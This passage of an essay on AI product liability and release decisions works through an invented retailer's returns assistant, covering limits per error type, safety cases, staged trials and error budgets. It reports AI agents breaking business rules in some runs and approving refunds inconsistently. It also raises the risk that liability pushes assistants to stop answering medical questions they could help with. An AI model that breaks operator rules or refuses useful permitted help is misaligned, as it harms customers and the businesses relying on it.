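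The argument works only if victims get paid, and most small losses never lead to a claim. Moffatt, who had kept a screenshot, spent 15 months pursuing a few hundred dollars. Many people never learn that an answer was wrong. Suppose the company earns five cents per user per day, or $500,000 in total, while its product does $5 million of harm a day. If the company pays for only 2% of that harm, it pays $100,000 a day and still makes money. Group lawsuits can collect small claims, as Apple's settlement over Siri did, and public authorities can sue without waiting for individuals. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on a single day in October 2026. But neither kind of lawsuit helps much with millions of different small errors that nobody recorded.

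In most civil cases, the claimant also has to show that the seller's fault or the defect more likely than not caused the harm. This can be difficult because a patient who delayed treatment may have had other reasons to wait, and the chatbot may answer differently when an expert repeats the question. If a safer design would have prevented two thirds of such injuries, each victim can argue that it would probably have prevented theirs. That argument fails for every victim if the design would have prevented only 40% of the injuries, even though the seller could have avoided many of them. The EU's presumptions make proof easier, but the claimant still has to show that the link is likely.

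The gap is larger for financial losses. A company selling an AI agent under its own brand in the EU will be liable for injuries even if it was not at fault, but this strict liability won't cover money the agent loses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which makes customers bear losses caused by its AI agent. Someone who loses savings this way would have to either rely on a contract that may favour the bank or prove carelessness, as Moffatt did. Agents that shop, book and pay will probably cause far more financial losses than injuries, so the argument from liability is weakest for some of the products companies most want to sell.

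Strict liability could also make sellers too cautious. A company that pays for every injury but earns only a few cents from each helpful answer might stop answering medical questions, even if its answers did more good than harm. The EU rules reduce this risk by making sellers liable only if the product is defective, but some risk remains while nobody knows how many mistakes a court will accept from a chatbot before calling it defective.

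## Working through a release decision

A company can judge whether a product is ready without knowing every way it could fail. It has to restrict what the product may do, set a maximum rate for each kind of harm, and find another way to handle anything it can't test well enough. This section uses the example of an invented retailer whose assistant has a million conversations a month about returns. The figures are illustrative, but the methods come from driverless cars, online services and other fields where engineers have to release products with some unknown faults.

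### What the assistant may do

The retailer first writes down the assistant's job. The assistant answers questions about opening hours and the returns policy, finds a customer's order and issues refunds of up to $200. It must pass larger refunds, payment disputes and reports of dangerous products to an employee. It refuses any other request, such as one for legal advice or a poem.

Makers of driverless cars call such a description an operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines it as the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. ASAM, which develops standards for the car industry, gives the example of a system that drives only on dry, four-lane divided motorways.

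*Defining the operating environment*, a University of York guide by Hawkins, says a car maker has to demonstrate that the car can drive safely within its domain, detect when the domain's conditions no longer hold, and then reach a safe state, for example by handing control to a human driver. A maker that can't demonstrate safety within the domain may have to narrow it further.

The assistant has an easy safe state, since an employee can take over the conversation, but it is harder to detect when that should happen. A car can measure rain, while the assistant has to interpret what customers write. A customer who writes "my drill smells odd, can I send it back?" is asking for a routine return and also describing a possible fire hazard.

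### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them. The maker must make the known hazards safe and search for unknown ones. The standard covers cases where every component works as designed and the vehicle is still dangerous. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues sent to a US standards agency, calls such cases directly analogous to the failures of AI agents.

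In the drill example, the assistant reads the returns policy correctly, creates a valid postage label and tells the customer to post the drill. Every part of the system has worked, but the drill's damaged battery could now catch fire in the post.

The retailer can collect known hazards from its complaints and published lists. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes fifteen hazards, including two that a retailer could easily overlook. A well-formed reply can break a business rule, such as one against refunds on clearance items. A system that switches to a cheaper model can also get worse without triggering an alert. If the retailer's system switched models in January, when people return Christmas presents, its tests of the usual model would no longer apply.

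No search will find every unknown hazard. The retailer can estimate how many kinds of hazard it has missed from the number it has seen only once, and it can limit the damage in advance by having ordinary code enforce the $200 cap on refunds.

### A limit for each kind of error

The retailer then sets a limit for each error according to the harm it does. The last column of the table applies the rule of three.

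| Error | Likely harm | Limit per conversation | Errors at that limit | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong opening hours | A wasted trip | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 a month | 3,000 |
| Wrong refund | Up to $200 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 a month | 30,000 |
| Dangerous advice about a faulty battery | Fire or injury | 1 in 10 million | 1 every ten months | 30 million |

The refund limit depends partly on how many wrong refunds the retailer can correct. If each one takes an employee half an hour, correcting 100 a month takes 50 hours. Customers who receive too little may not notice, so the retailer can't rely on complaints to find these errors.

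Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of its handbook on running online services, also distinguishes errors by harm. If a contacts app sometimes failed to display a profile picture, Google would fix the fault while the app kept running, but it would consider taking the whole service down if the app showed someone's private contacts to another user.

Google also warns against paying too much for reliability. If a service earns $1 million and each request has equal value, raising its success rate from 99.9% to 99.99% brings in $900 more, so the improvement is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. This calculation is a sensible way to set a limit for answers about opening hours but a bad way to set one for answers about battery fires, because most of the harm from a fire falls on people other than the retailer.

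### What the tests can show

A million conversations a month is about 33,000 a day, so the retailer can collect 30,000 refund trials from a few days of old conversations. It replays them through the assistant and has software compare the assistant's refund decisions with the employees'. Employees make mistakes too. If they got one refund in 1,000 wrong, the software would flag about 30 cases in which the assistant was right, and somebody would have to check them.

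An assistant that decided refunds by itself would probably fail this test, because GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6% of its runs on the airline tasks. The retailer should therefore let ordinary code calculate the amount from the order. The model only identifies the item and the reason for the return, and the customer confirms both before the code issues the refund. The retailer should also repeat some trials to check for inconsistent decisions. Princeton University gives the example of an agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts, which enforces the company's policy unevenly and exposes the company to legal claims.

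To pass reliably, the assistant has to be much better than the limit. If it gets one refund in 20,000 wrong, which is half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without an error. For a 90% chance, its error rate has to be about 1 in 300,000. The retailer can choose a longer test that tolerates a mistake, since one error in about 47,000 trials also meets the limit. But the retailer has to choose before the test starts, because extending it only after seeing an error gives a bad assistant a second chance to pass.

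The retailer cannot practically test whether the limit for dangerous advice is met, because 30 million trials would take two and a half years of conversations. It could limit testing to conversations about possible hazards, but if these make up one in 500, it would need 60,000 of them and receive 2,000 a month, which would take just as long.

So the model should not give this advice. Instead, a product-safety specialist writes a fixed reply telling the customer to stop using the product and not to charge or mail it. The software displays this reply and passes the conversation to an employee.

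### A written argument for the battery rule

The fixed reply protects customers only if it appears when they need it, so the retailer uses two checks. If the catalogue marks a product as containing a battery, the software handles the return with fixed text and menus, and the model writes nothing. For other products, a separate program looks for signs of danger in the customer's message.

The retailer can set out the reasoning as a safety case, a written argument in which evidence supports each claim. Its claim is that fewer than one conversation in 10 million will lead to dangerous battery advice from the model:

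| Step | Highest rate assumed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The customer describes a possible battery hazard | 1 in 500 | Employees' records from the past year |
| The catalogue fails to mark the product | 1 in 200 of those | 600 past hazard reports, all for marked products |
| The second check misses the danger | 1 in 100 of those | 300 test messages, all caught |

Multiplying the three rates gives 1 in 10 million, even if the model gives dangerous advice every time a message gets past both checks. The retailer now needs 900 trials instead of 30 million, because it is testing the two checks rather than the model.

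The last step is the weakest because products that the catalogue fails to mark are probably unusual, such as a heated glove or a musical card, and their owners may never mention a battery. If the second check misses half of these messages instead of one in 100, dangerous advice could reach five customers a month. The 300 test messages therefore have to be about unmarked products. At the assumed rates, the retailer receives only about ten such messages a month, so it would have to write most of them itself. It might do better to spend the time correcting the catalogue.

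A single pass mark would have hidden this weakness. The safety case shows critics which number to dispute and the retailer where a little work would reduce the risk most.

OpenAI wants safety cases for training its most advanced models, and its first guidelines for them cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents. The company expects the cases to be hard to make rigorous because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The retailer has an easier job because its argument depends mostly on a catalogue and a few lines of code, which engineers can inspect.

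### A trial with a stopping rule

The retailer next gives the assistant to 1% of its customers, chosen at random so that they resemble the rest. Before the trial begins, the retailer writes down that it will withdraw the assistant if it makes four wrong refunds in the first 10,000 conversations. Otherwise, the retailer widens access to 10% for a month, with a new limit of 18 wrong refunds.

| Stage | Conversations | Wrong refunds that stop it | Chance of stopping at the permitted error rate | At twice that rate | At ten times that rate |
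|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of customers | 10,000 | 4 | 2% | 14% | 99% |
| 10% of customers | 100,000 | 18 | 1% | 70% | Almost 100% |

The first stage will almost certainly catch a terrible assistant after four wrong refunds, but it will usually miss one that makes twice as many mistakes as it should, so the retailer needs the second stage. The staff can check the total every day without increasing the chance of a false alarm, because the count never goes down. Daily checks would increase that chance if the rule used the average error rate so far, since a few early mistakes could push the average over the limit by chance.

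These percentages assume that the retailer finds every wrong refund. In the first stage, employees can read all 10,000 conversations. At two minutes each, this takes about 330 hours, or a month's work for two people. In the second stage they can read only a sample, and software has to compare the remaining refunds with the orders. If that comparison finds only half the errors, there will have been about 36 wrong refunds by the time the count reaches 18.

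The battery rule needs a stricter trigger. If the model writes its own advice about a battery hazard even once, the retailer pauses the assistant. The first stage will include only about 20 conversations about these hazards, so a month without an incident is weak evidence that the safeguards work.

An autumn trial is also weak evidence of how the assistant will perform in January, when gifts come back without receipts and often from people who didn't buy them. The retailer could keep the assistant at 10% until it has been through one January, or have employees handle gift returns until then.

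### Error budgets and updates

After the full launch, the limit of 100 wrong refunds a month becomes an error budget. Teams that run online services use such budgets to decide when to risk a change. In Google's example, a service with 2.5 million requests a day and a target of 99.99% may fail on 250 of them. Developers may release new features until the budget is used up, and then they stop and work on reliability.

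*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out such a rule for a game service. If errors over the past four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts every change except urgent repairs and security fixes. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must investigate it and fix the cause. Under the same rule, the retailer would investigate any fault that produced more than 20 wrong refunds.

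The assistant again has to average fewer wrong refunds than its limit allows. If it averaged 100 a month, it would exceed the limit by chance in nearly half of all months, compared with about 1% of months if it averaged 80.

Error budgets don't fit language models perfectly, because a server usually records a failed request as a failure but records a wrong refund as completed. If the retailer counted only complaints, and one customer in five complained, it would count 100 errors after making 500 wrong refunds and think it had just reached its budget. The retailer therefore has to keep auditing for as long as it runs the assistant.

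Halting changes also creates risk. Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep building features during a freeze, the unreleased changes pile up and almost inevitably cause a series of faulty releases afterwards. The retailer can reduce this risk by releasing its changes one at a time when the freeze ends.

Thurgood attributes about 70% of outages to changes, which is a good reason to treat a new model as a new product. The retailer reruns the refund trials and the hazard messages, adds new ones, and again starts with 1% of customers. Princeton University also recommends retesting at regular intervals, since newer models are not always more reliable.

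This sequence takes at least two months. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's everyday model in May, June and August 2026, so a company testing every version this thoroughly would have fallen behind. The retailer should choose a supplier that lets it stay on a fixed version, and it should skip some updates.

### How companies decide

OpenAI follows a similar sequence of research, use by staff and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short of the company's standard, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

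The company itself makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers the most severe risks, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

OpenAI's system card for the August 2026 update to ChatGPT shows how the company weighs mixed results. OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the June version of its predecessor on deliberately difficult prompts. It found no statistically significant difference in most categories of prohibited content, but worse results for gore and sexual content. It added a filter against graphic sexual content and released the model, despite also finding a worse result on simulated conversations about self-harm.

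Comparing each version with the last has two weaknesses that a fixed limit avoids. First, small declines can add up. On the difficult prompts about sexual content, the share of unacceptable replies rose from 1.1% with the May version to 3.0% in June and 8.6% in August. Second, a small test can miss a real decline, even when the failure rate has nearly doubled. The share for extremism rose from 5.7% to 9.4%, which OpenAI counts as no significant difference. The published scores fit a test of 53 prompts, in which case the failures rose from three to five, and that could easily be chance.

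Many AI companies have written rules for when to halt development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists such rules among the features that these companies' policies share, along with set times for testing. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends setting risk thresholds in advance and being prepared to pause a release. But these policies are mainly about disasters. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI sets its threshold for systemic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident. A retailer can also set a threshold in advance, but it would need to choose a different number.

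Even ordinary online services often lacked written limits. McCoy and Forsgren (2020) surveyed industry professionals for *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* and found that nearly 54% of respondents did not use the kind of reliability targets that error budgets require. The survey predates today's AI products, and practice may have improved since.

### What the method costs and where it can fail

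Narrowing the assistant's domain gives up much of a language model's flexibility, but the retailer can estimate what this costs. If 8% of a million monthly conversations fall outside the domain and each takes $5 of an employee's time, the cost is $400,000 a month. The retailer can also use these conversations to decide what to add next. If 30,000 of them are about warranties, it can test the assistant on warranty questions and add them to the domain. Hawkins similarly recommends that engineers working on cars start with a rough description of the domain and refine it with experience.

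This answer is much weaker for a general assistant. Its makers can treat some subjects, such as medicine doses, more strictly, but first they have to recognise every message that touches on them. People will also ask things nobody planned for, so the method can make parts of the assistant safer but can't show that the whole product is ready.

The limits are value judgements, and no test can supply them. Suppose one dangerous reply in ten leads to a serious injury. A limit of 1 in 10 million then permits one injury about every eight years, and a limit of 1 in a million permits one every ten months. OpenAI's threshold also involves a value judgement, since it treats 50 deaths as equivalent to $1 billion of damage, or $20 million per death.

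The retailer can at least show a written limit to customers, product-safety specialists or an insurer before the launch, so that they can dispute it. It can also compare the limit with how often its employees give dangerous advice. If they do so in one conversation in a million and the limit is stricter than that, keeping an assistant that meets the limit off the market would allow injuries that it would have prevented.

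Commercial pressure is the hardest problem because a company can change its own rule. Google acknowledges that error budgets work only if the reliability team has the authority to stop a launch, and that a team struggling to release features may loosen its target. Google's *Implementing SLOs* calls a target "without teeth" if nobody uses it to make decisions. Under Thurgood's policy, disputes go to the chief technology officer, who may also want the new features.

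A company can also keep the rule and change what counts as an error. Thurgood's policy lets a team carry on with other work if the errors came from users outside the target's scope. That is reasonable when the errors came from the company's own load tests. But a retailer under pressure might leave a wrong refund out of the count by deciding that the customer had described the item badly.

Competition makes this worse. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI argues a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals, and proposes that developers adopt common thresholds. Such rules would help if they were enforced, but the proposal does not set the first threshold, and it concerns systems far more powerful than a returns assistant.

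The retailer can make its rule harder to bend. It can have software withdraw the assistant automatically at the fourth wrong refund and keep it off unless managers decide to restart it. Someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch should classify the errors. The retailer should apply any looser limit only to the next release and record the reason in writing. Managers could still override these measures, but they would have to do it openly and leave a record that a court could later ask to see.
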